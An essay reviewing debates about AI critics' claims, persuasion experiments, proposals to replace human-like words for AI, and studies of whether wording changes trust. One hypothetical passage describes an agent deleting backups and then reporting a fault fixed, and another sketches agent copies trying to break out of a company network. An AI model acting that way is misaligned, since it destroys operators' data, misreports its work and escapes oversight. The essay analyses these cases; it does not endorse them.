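The machine doesn't have to be as good as the radiologists for the chain to profit. Let W be the pay it saves, F the vendor's fee, L the total damage done by worse diagnoses, and s the share of that damage that the chain has to bear. It comes out ahead if

s × L < W − F

In Doctorow's example, W − F is $10 million. Suppose the extra mistakes do $40 million of damage a year and the chain bears a fifth of it. The chain loses $8 million but is still $2 million better off, while patients and insurers pay for the other $32 million. Managers might also make the trade because a salesman has persuaded them that L is close to zero.

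So a critic can say without contradiction that AI does a job badly and that people will lose their jobs to it. But if the chain had to pay for all the damage, it would want its radiologists back. Doctorow answers that by then most of them couldn't be found and rehired, so the loss would last even if the chain stopped using the technology. Still, in trades where customers notice bad work and can easily go elsewhere, an incompetent machine is unlikely to displace most workers for good. Bender and Hanna don't claim that it will, and the Cubist effect comes partly from setting their prediction beside Doctorow's.

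### Changing people's minds

The critics can't make the same argument about elections, because anyone who fears that a chatbot will change voters' minds has to grant that it is good at persuasion.

In experiments, AI is very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. For the tests of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

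The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned bonuses based on how they did relative to the AI. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI shifted it by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they didn't improve significantly. The AI averaged 294 words a reply, against the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. It lost its advantage over them only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed.

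Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI against professional fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Accuracy seems to have mattered little, since the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's feeling that the partner had made things up was only 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match.

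A propagandist could use a model's ability to persuade. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Belief moved substantially in both directions. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The harm a model can do therefore depends on its safeguards as well as its skill at persuasion.

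Unlike most voters, all these participants had agreed to sit through a conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. For eight weeks, some of the study's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question,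 while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

The hidden campaign may have had so little effect because people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot. A one-point effect could still decide a close election if a company ran such a campaign on all its users. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots are already steering voters without their noticing, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. In a follow-up five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

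Evidence from real campaigns supports this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that Republican groups paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, and that polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and seeing an advertisement is different from having a conversation. His figures on text messages are more useful. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters got replies from 1.7 per cent of them. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been less than 0.4 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that voters' attention is the scarce resource. He cites an estimate that a model can win over a voter for $48 to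 $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a real saving, but it doesn't fundamentally change politics.

A critic can therefore say that chatbots persuade people and are poor sources of fact, because persuading and informing are different tasks. A critic can also worry about the quantity of synthetic text, which can make good information harder to find even if it convinces no one. But it is inconsistent to call chatbots mere autocomplete that can't do anything well and then warn that they will talk the public out of its convictions.

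### Dangerous stupidity, and capable systems that fail

The idea that stupid machines are the real threat predates chatbots. In July 2015, TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* gave the example of a machine with no sense of context that makes paper clips until the world is overrun with them. People who fear superintelligence use the same example to warn about competence. Both readings are fair because the machine is very good at making paper clips but cannot judge when to stop.

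Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made a fuller argument in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He thought the danger came from machines that were "too dumb", because people who see a program win at Go assume it is clever in other ways and trust it where they shouldn't. He wrote that such machines threatened individuals, not humanity, but he described an exception. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983, would have used satellites to detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers to destroy the missiles within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started a nuclear war. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had stopped the response. Misplaced trust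 in a bad system could therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe on the scale that the extinction statement warned of.

Bundy expected future programs to be "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else". His examples included Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but couldn't do anything else. That description is now out of date, because a single language model can argue about policy, raise money and write code. Its abilities are still uneven, but its strengths and weaknesses can appear in the same conversation. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes a large study of political persuasion in which researchers checked nearly half a million claims by chatbots. The arguments that contained the most information were the most persuasive, but they also tended to be less accurate.

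A system can be highly capable and unreliable at once, and it may be dangerous for both reasons. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), which would be disastrous in a benefits office. But if ten copies attempt the task independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent, and one success is enough if the task is to break out of a company's network. Both framings could therefore be right, brittle automation about the benefits office and superintelligence risk about the network. The agent's unreliability would protect the company only if a failed attempt alerted somebody who could stop the other copies.

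## Proposals to replace human-like words for AI

Critics blame some of the misplaced trust in AI on the words used to describe it. A customer who is told that a product understands, reasons and decides has some reason to treat its output as a considered opinion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) made an early version of this complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He objected to "wishful mnemonics", names that programmers gave to parts of a program based on what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott wanted him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could convince himself or anyone else that it did some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in a summary also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to making the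 mistakes he ridiculed.

McDermott didn't rule out human-like names for programs permanently. He wrote that a programmer who used one was begging the question "until proven innocent", so good enough evidence could justify the name.

### From SALAMI to "probabilistic automation"

McDermott was addressing programmers, who could inspect the program themselves. Later proposals were for the public, and several would have replaced the name of the whole field. In November 2019 Stefano Quintarelli suggested SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". David Gunkel, who writes on the philosophy of technology, says Quintarelli wanted to avoid an "implicit bias" in the name "artificial intelligence". The acronym makes familiar questions sound silly, and the newsletter Creative Good quotes some of Quintarelli's examples, such as whether SALAMI will have emotions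 and whether you could fall in love with one. Bender and Hanna recommend the term in *The AI Con*, along with "mathy maths" and "a racist pile of linear algebra".

On an Italian mailing list, a subscriber named Giacomo (2019) objected that the word "learning" in SALAMI was still too human. He proposed "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which keeps the acronym, though "aiming" is open to the same objection. Gunkel objects that SALAMI and "applied statistics", the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion, fit only statistical systems and leave out programs that follow hand-written rules. He would go back to "cybernetics", Norbert Wiener's 1948 name for the science of communication and control in animals and machines. A thermostat regulates temperature without any concept of hot or cold, and a cyberneticist can explain how it does so without settling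 whether it thinks.

In March 2022, Tucker announced in *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022) that the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, which she directs, would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Tucker thought the prediction had come true because of marketing, without a matching advance in the machines. She cited research by the FrameWorks Institute which found that members of the public talked about predictive algorithms as a kind of divination. They stressed that an algorithm needed good data, but didn't seem to recognise that someone had built the algorithm.

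Tucker proposed several practices rather than a single substitute. Her staff would describe each technology as specifically as they could, say what companies or governments were keeping secret about it, name the companies responsible, and attribute agency only to people. "Machine learning" might become "machine training", which sounds like something a person does with a machine. She wrote this eight months before the release of ChatGPT, when she saw no sign of a computer that people would reliably mistake for a human.

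Bender's best-known coinages replace "language model" and "chatbot". *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of ‘AI’* (Bender, 2024) uses "synthetic text generating machines" and "text synthesis machines". Calling the text "synthetic" is a warning not to look for an author's intention in it. She has also used a harsher version, "synthetic text extruding machine", which suggests plastic coming out of a nozzle.

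"Probabilistic automation" is the most sober of the replacements. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues (2024) use it for systems built on statistical analysis of large datasets. They think discussions become clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. This works well for software that ranks job applications, but less well for a chatbot, because its users choose the tasks and may think of new ones.

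### Four kinds of human-like wording

Renaming the field does not change the verbs people use to describe its systems. Drawing on earlier research, Inie and colleagues sorted human-like descriptions into four categories. The first presents the machine as a cognizer that knows, believes or decides. Another presents it as an agent that collects, monitors or chooses. The other two are biological metaphors, such as neurons and synapses, and verbs of communication, as when users "ask" the machine something and it "tells" them the answer. The categories overlap, since a computer that "decides" is both a thinker and an agent.

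Inie and colleagues checked individual words with FrameNet, a database that lists the roles a word calls for. "Imagine", for example, calls for someone who imagines, so a description that puts a computer in that role is anthropomorphic. This grammatical test can't separate a misleading sentence from a harmless one such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park". Experiments are needed to tell whether such wording makes readers trust a system more, and Inie and colleagues' survey found no overall difference.

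Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, turned the categories into advice for journalists, researchers and everyone else. They object even to human-like words for failure. Saying that a system "ignored" an instruction suggests it could have paid attention, and saying that it "lied" suggests it meant to. They advise writers to say who is using a system and for what purpose, and often to describe its inputs and outputs. They also prefer "good for" to "good at", because "good at" implies a skill. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the privacy group EPIC, made a similar appeal about generative AI in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, which appeared a day after Bender and Inie's article.

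The advice about input and output is the most useful part, because it can expose a product that couldn't work. Bender had applied it in 2024 to headlines about software that identifies mental disorders from a person's voice. Once a writer states that the input is a recording and the output is a diagnosis, readers have an obvious reason to ask whether a recording contains enough information for a diagnosis.

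"Good for" is a less satisfactory replacement. A company that wants to know whether strangers could use a model to attack its network has to ask what the model can do for any user, including people whose purposes the company doesn't know, and the ordinary word for that is "capability."

### Rewriting four news sentences

Bender and Inie in effect advise finding the word that gives the machine a human role, putting the responsible person or organisation in that role instead, and then stating the input and output.

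**"AI verifies the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits."** This wording attributes agency to the AI. A state pays a contractor to do the checking, so both belong in the sentence. Tucker's version of a similar sentence named the company ID.me and the face-matching algorithm it used, Amazon Rekognition. The sentence becomes: "The state pays ID.me to check claimants' identities with Amazon Rekognition, which scores how closely images of faces match." A reader can then look up Rekognition's record, including its false matches of members of Congress to mugshots, and ask what score counts as a match. But the sentence will be wrong once the state changes contractor, and it doesn't cover states that use different software.

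The sentence "An airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a refund" uses a verb of communication, "told". The strict rewrite is "A customer typed a question about refunds into software on an airline's website, and the software displayed text stating that he could claim one." This makes it clear that the airline put the software there, but it leaves out the important fact that the customer reasonably took the text as the airline's answer. "The airline told a customer, through its chatbot, that he could claim a refund" is shorter and better, because it keeps the human verb but makes its subject the airline, which can be sued.

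*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans." The word "hallucinate" implies that the model has cognition. A replacement is "Anthropic's chief executive says AI models output false statements less often than people do." The replacement should also state the input, but the headline doesn't give it. The comparison means little unless readers know which questions the models were given and which people answered the same ones. The new wording is also less precise, because "false statements" covers too much. A model that copies an outdated figure from a website has output a false statement, but most people who talk about hallucination mean something more like a fluent citation of a book that doesn't exist.

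In "Artificial brain learns to spot tumours", "brain" is a biological metaphor, and "learns" leaves out the people who did the training. A version that includes those people and states the input and output is "Researchers trained a program on scans that doctors had labelled, and it now scores new scans for signs of a tumour." Because this version mentions the doctors' labels, a reader can ask how often the doctors were wrong and whether their patients resembled the reader. Specialists lose the hint that the program is a neural network, but "trained" keeps the main point of "learns", that nobody wrote down rules for what a tumour looks like.

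A reporter would have to make some phone calls to write most of these versions. That is a better argument for the method than any theory about readers' psychology, but it also means a reporter on deadline may not use it.

### Words with two meanings, and verbs in statutes

LaCroix and colleagues accuse AI researchers of "glosslighting" (from "glossary" and "gaslight"), a more serious charge than carelessness. A researcher gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition. The press and investors hear the familiar meaning and are impressed, and if anyone objects, the researcher can point to the technical definition. LaCroix and colleagues describe this as strategic polysemy, in which a speaker benefits from two related meanings of a word at once.

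*AI as Brittle Automation* gives "hallucination" as one example. The word ordinarily means perceiving something that isn't there, but in AI it means false or fabricated output from a system that perceives nothing. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, but in practice it often means training a model to score well on a narrow substitute, such as people's ratings of its answers. The paper's best evidence comes from a well-known study of "chain of thought", the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. That study is titled "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", but its body leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

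The history of "hallucination" fits the theory less well. LaCroix and colleagues report that text-processing researchers were already using the word in 1982 for complete misreadings that a system gave with no sign of error. Those researchers thought it would probably be better for the system to produce nothing. The word was a criticism then, and it still embarrasses the companies whose products it describes.

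LaCroix and colleagues say glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive. They hold speakers responsible if they could have foreseen that the public would be misled, if the consequences are serious, and if they could have chosen another word. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the charge of glosslighting depend on how readers respond. Computer "memory" and computer "viruses" also have two meanings, and they seem to have misled hardly anyone. LaCroix and colleagues accept that metaphors can help science. The way psychologists talked about reward influenced the design of learning algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do.

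Proponents of replacing human-like words for AI also argue that these words reinforce fears of superintelligence. That may be true for some newspaper readers, but the fear can be stated without those words, as the possibility that a program will keep selecting actions that lead to the same result even when people try to stop it. Whether anyone could build such a program is an engineering question, and describing it in different words wouldn't make it safer.

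Careless verbs in a law can affect who is liable. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) points out that some legislation describes tools as making consequential decisions, which blurs the line between a system's output and somebody's choice to act on it. It recommends that statutes describe systems as detecting, classifying, scoring or ranking, and reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. It also recommends that the law name who sets the thresholds. Human verbs cause problems in purchasing too, because a contract for a system that can "see an apple" is harder to enforce than one that specifies the image conditions and the tolerable error rate.

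The benefit is probably modest, and Brookings itself claims only an improvement "at the margin". It notes that many state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor, and a definition elsewhere in the act saying that AI "decides" doesn't release a company from those duties. Insisting that a person always decides also carries a risk, because sometimes nobody looks at the case and the law needs wording for that. The European Union's data protection regulation uses the phrase "a decision based solely on automated processing".

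Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, makes a related argument against promising "trustworthy AI" in official documents. Trust between people involves more than reliance, because breaking it is a betrayal, which a machine's failure is not. "Reliable" would be enough, and it doesn't imply good intentions. Deroy questions the defence that officials should use the public's own categories, as they do when they leave alcohol out of "drugs", because the public may not have a consistent view of AI. She limits her argument to public institutions and calls minimal, goal-directed agency a grey area. AI agents fall within that area.

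### What the plainer words leave out

The usual philosophical defence of human-like language comes from Daniel Dennett. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code is impractical. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It treats beliefs and desires as tools for prediction, so anyone can use it without first deciding what is going on inside the machine.

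Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, agrees that the stance is natural and usually harmless. People say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but nobody asks it to get it right next time. He worries that people will forget they are using shorthand when the machine answers in fluent sentences. He argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact about the world, though he doesn't claim that a system based on a language model could never merit talk of belief. A footnote in his follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), mentions treating the model as playing a role as another way to keep the human words.

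People ask chatbots to get it right next time, which they wouldn't ask of Shanahan's watch. Sometimes it works, as Costello and colleagues found when they told a model to be accurate.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word "belief" is useful for prediction. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. The model received 16 differently worded requests for each case. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

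For the most capable models, one number predicted the answers well. It put the cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and adding a second number didn't noticeably help. One number couldn't have predicted the answers if they depended mostly on the wording of each request. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For capable models, the method also worked on whole types of request and whole subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it.

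"Belief" is a more useful name for the number than *z*, the symbol Smolin and Wilder use in their equations, because it tells an observer which way the number should push each answer. If a model believes disease is likely, it should also recommend a test and accept a bet on its result. The term "synthetic text" gives no reason to expect the answers to be consistent. The result covers only yes-or-no questions, and it doesn't show that a model understands kidneys. On that larger question, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more open to the idea of machine minds but grants that everyone who believes in them may be mistaken.

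This is close to what McDermott wanted, which was for evidence to justify a program's name. Evidence now justifies the word "belief", in a limited sense, for some models but not others. Bender and Inie offer no way to justify such words, since for them even "the most flawless execution" of a task wouldn't make a system intelligent.

Some of the replacements would fail McDermott's test too. G0034 is neutral, but "extruding" suggests a cheap, uniform product, and it would apply equally to a correct proof and a made-up citation. Inie and colleagues argue for more careful description, yet refer to "the blight of publicly-available Large Language Models". The critics are entitled to their opinion of the technology, but when they build it into their terms, they do what they accuse marketers of doing.

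A newspaper might report, "The agent noticed that the disk was full, decided to delete the backups, and told the engineer that the problem was fixed." On Bender and Inie's method, "noticed" becomes a report of a full disk in the model's input, "decided" becomes a command in its output, and "told" becomes more text. A version that restores the people might read, "An engineer asked a program to fix a storage fault and gave it permission to delete any file. The language model inside it output a command that deleted the backups, then text stating that the fault was fixed." This improves on the original by mentioning the permission, which was the engineer's mistake.

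But in the rewrite, nobody chooses to delete the backups. Tucker's rule is to attribute agency to people and never to the technology, yet the engineer only asked for a repair, and the developers had never heard of this disk. "Automation" normally suggests that somebody set the steps in advance, which nobody did here. LaCroix and colleagues describe an agent as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. That is accurate, but it is equally true of an agent that books flights, so it can't explain why this one deleted the backups.

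The human-like version suggests that the agent was trying to free up space, which the engineer can test by protecting the backups and filling the disk again. If the agent compresses old logs or moves files elsewhere, "trying to free up space" helped predict behavior that "output a command" did not. If it repeats the forbidden command until it runs out of attempts, the phrase was a wishful mnemonic. Accounts of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 differ in the same choice of verb.

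A good sentence about the disk would keep both the person and the goal: "An engineer gave the agent permission to delete any file, and it selected the backups to free up space." "Selected" is safer than "decided" because AI researchers have long used "agent" to mean, roughly, a system that selects actions. It also leaves "decided" for the engineer who gave the permission. "To free up space" should stay only if the agent passes the engineer's test.

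## Experiments on whether wording changes trust and belief

Bender and Inie wrote in January 2026 that human-like wording promotes "misplaced trust" and over-reliance, which is part of the case for plainer words. Two years earlier, they had helped test the claim about trust in the survey that used the term "probabilistic automation", and the results didn't support it.

### Sixteen fictional products

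Inie and colleagues invented 16 products and paired them by type, such as two drones or two legal advice systems. They wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each product, one with human-like wording and one without. Their 954 participants compared the products in all eight pairs, reading one pitch in each style every time. The first 333 said both which product they would trust more for their own use and which would give its users better output, and the rest answered only one of these questions. On each question, participants chose the product with the human-like pitch about 51 per cent of the time, a difference from an even split that chance could easily produce.

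The four categories of human-like wording seemed at first to differ. In the first round, pitches that presented the machine as a thinker received 56.5 per cent of the choices about personal trust. That figure fell to 49.8 per cent when the researchers assigned each category to different products. Wording that presented the machine as an agent then had the highest figure, 55 per cent, but it was now used for the products that the thinker pitches had described in the first round, two recommender systems and two personal assistants. People apparently liked human-like pitches for those products, whichever category they read. Biological metaphors and verbs of communication stayed between 47 and 52 per cent in both rounds.

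Over the two rounds, participants chose the human-like pitch about 56 per cent of the time for both recommender systems and personal assistants. For drones, they chose it only 43 per cent of the time in the first round and about half the time in the second. Inie and colleagues also report that people preferred the plain version of a legal product called Judy and the human-like version of its rival, JurisDecide. This is probably because the random assignment showed that combination to 346 people and the reverse to only 274. Of those who saw a human-like Judy, 47 per cent chose it, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw a human-like JurisDecide.

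Gender, education, socio-economic status and computer knowledge made no significant difference. Age did, but only for personal trust. People aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred the human-like pitches, while people over 65 strongly preferred the plain ones. These groups had only 26 and 37 people, respectively, and there is no obvious reason for the preference to reverse at 66. Inie and colleagues draw no general conclusion from this result.

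The forced choice limits what the survey can establish. Many participants distrusted both products and wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils, so differences between the products may have hidden any effect of the wording. The comments also showed that plainer wording misled some participants who cared whether a product used neural networks or AI. One expected JurisDecide to be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", when the pitch had called them "weighted networks". Another would trust an assistant with personal data "more than any AI" if it ran on "automatic pattern matching".

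### When the name is the only clue

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) varied only the term for a system in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In their first study, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each rated one of ten terms. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "machine learning", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model". Bender and Inie mention the competence finding as a reason to think the term misleads. But the term made no significant difference when the same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

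The second study measured trust among 622 participants, who read about a factory that assigned maintenance work or a call centre that rated its employees. The decision was made by a human manager in some versions and by a system with one of six names in the others. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". Of the six, the statistical model was trusted most in the call centre and least in the factory, so the effect of a name depends on the task. Trust in "automated system", the name closest to the critics' own term, did not differ significantly from trust in "artificial intelligence".

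A name can therefore make a system sound more competent without making people trust it more. A newspaper that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "algorithm" to make its readers warier might have the opposite effect. But participants gave these answers before ChatGPT was released, and "artificial intelligence" may have different associations now. They also knew almost nothing about the system except its name.

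### Longer passages and videos

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants in the United States a much longer text, seven or eight pages adapted from published articles about language models or recommendation systems. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The analysis covers the 815 participants who passed a reading test.

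Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something has no effect. For the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the data weakly favoured an effect on the teacher question, favoured no effect on seven measures, and were inconclusive on five.

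A separate group of 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The safety testing result is less secure because the questions before and after were different and there was no control group. But the change in opinion about AI's effect on society is large enough to show that one sitting can alter people's views. Surprisingly, the warnings had no clear effect on whether people expected to lose control of AI.

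Unlike the questions above, those in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) measured whether readers would trust a particular system. In this preregistered experiment with 280 Italians, one group read a history of AI, another read about its technical abilities, and a control group read a recipe for tiramisu. Neither text about AI raised trust significantly above the control group's level. The system's purpose mattered more, with people trusting AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in personal relationships. The history was not written specifically to make AI sound human, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about human-like words.

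Deroy and John Dorsch have since tested the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" on automotive AI. Hou and colleagues count that experiment and Inie's among those that found no overall effect on people's judgements.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they showed 470 Americans either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led viewers to rate the models higher across 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, with an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale against 2.40 for everyone else. Yet the companion group reported less trust in the models' output than the group that saw the tool video, at 4.31 against 4.77.

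Nine months later, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, and answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Participants submitted Theta's answer about 75 per cent of the time, with all four groups between 74 and 77 per cent. The videos affected this rate only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had seen the machine video submitted its answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent across all groups.

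That five-point difference is the most encouraging result for the critics, because it concerns what people did with a bad answer. But the machine video also explained how a language model generates text in more depth than the tool video did. That explanation, rather than the wording, may have made people more alert. If so, a journalist who only replaced "thinks" with "computes" would not get the same benefit.

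The results conflict less than they seem to, because the noun changed ratings when people had nothing else to judge by, while changing the verbs made little difference when they had several pages of information. Higher stated trust also did not come with greater reliance in the video comparison, where the tool video produced more trust than the companion video but no more agreement with Theta.

A chatbot's own manner seems to matter more than how other people describe it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Warmth and the chatbot's apparent grasp of the user's point of view both predicted trust. A company can write a strictly technical manual for a chatbot that talks like a friend, but most users will spend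 more time with the chatbot than with the manual.

### Who gets the blame

Wording might also shift blame from a company to its software, as Brookings fears. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested this with a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. Half of the versions made the software the subject, as in "Dr. A.I. made an error", and the others presented it as something the company had built. The 122 participants, all recruited from university classes, rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

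On average, participants rated the company's responsibility at 72 when Dr. A.I. was the subject of the sentence and 69 when it wasn't, which is slight evidence against the worry that such wording shifts responsibility away from the company. But in a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, participants held the company less responsible when the software was the subject. Those with little experience of AI also held the software more responsible in that version. The paper relies more on the model because the ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, which makes averages a poor guide. That is reasonable, but an effect that appears only after such an adjustment needs a larger sample before anyone changes a law because of it.

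The way researchers ask about blame also affects the results. Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people then tended to blame the company less if they had to divide the blame among the parties, but blamed it as much as before if they rated each party separately. When people divide a fixed total, any blame they give the AI must come from another party's share. A court can't make software pay damages, so the separate ratings are probably the better guide to what people would want a company to pay.

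### What the critics can reply

One reply is that the effect of wording builds up over years. Bender and Inie point out that people learn patterns of language from each other, and that an odd phrase becomes ordinary if enough people keep using it. Bender traces the public's picture of thinking machines back through Isaac Asimov's stories to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* If so, one more article can't add much to a century of stories about robots, and effects in a single session should be small. Hou and colleagues accept that longer exposure might have larger effects. By the same reasoning, one newspaper would accomplish very little by changing its vocabulary.

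Evidence of gradual change is mixed. Slides from a Stanford University lecture report that the metaphors people chose for AI became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer between 2023 and 2024. Chatbots were changing and spreading at the time, so press language may not have contributed to the shift. On a different measure, Chen and colleagues found a small shift in the opposite direction. Ratings of language models' cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and knowing things, fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between their two studies, while ratings of emotional capacities stayed about the same.

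Using a model may counteract the stories people hear about it. In the second study, people who had watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive abilities at 5.41 if they had first worked through Theta's unreliable answers, and at 5.83 if they hadn't. Hou and colleagues also tested whether human-like wording spreads from reader to reader by having participants describe a chatbot conversation before and after they read. For the passages about language models, the evidence favored, by about 18 to 1, the conclusion that the wording had no effect on how people wrote.

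Critics also reply that accuracy is worth having whether or not it changes anyone's trust. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call human-like descriptions of generative AI "technically inaccurate" and treat the harm as a further objection. Experiments on readers can't refute this argument, because an error is worth correcting even if nobody noticed it, like a wrong date in a newspaper. The argument is a good reason to name the contractor that checks benefit claimants' faces, but a weaker reason to drop "belief" where Smolin and Wilder found that the word helps to predict a model's answers. It also doesn't support the separate claim that human-like words cause over-reliance, which Bender and Inie still made in 2026 without mentioning their own survey's result.

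### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would follow people for months while they used a real system. A large employer could give all its staff the same AI assistant and randomly assign each office a style of wording for the manuals, menus and training. One group of offices would get human-like wording, another would get plain wording, and a third would get plain wording with an explanation of how the assistant produces text and where it tends to fail. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the wording from that of the explanation, which Chen and colleagues' machine video combined. The assistant's own style of conversation would have to stay the same throughout.

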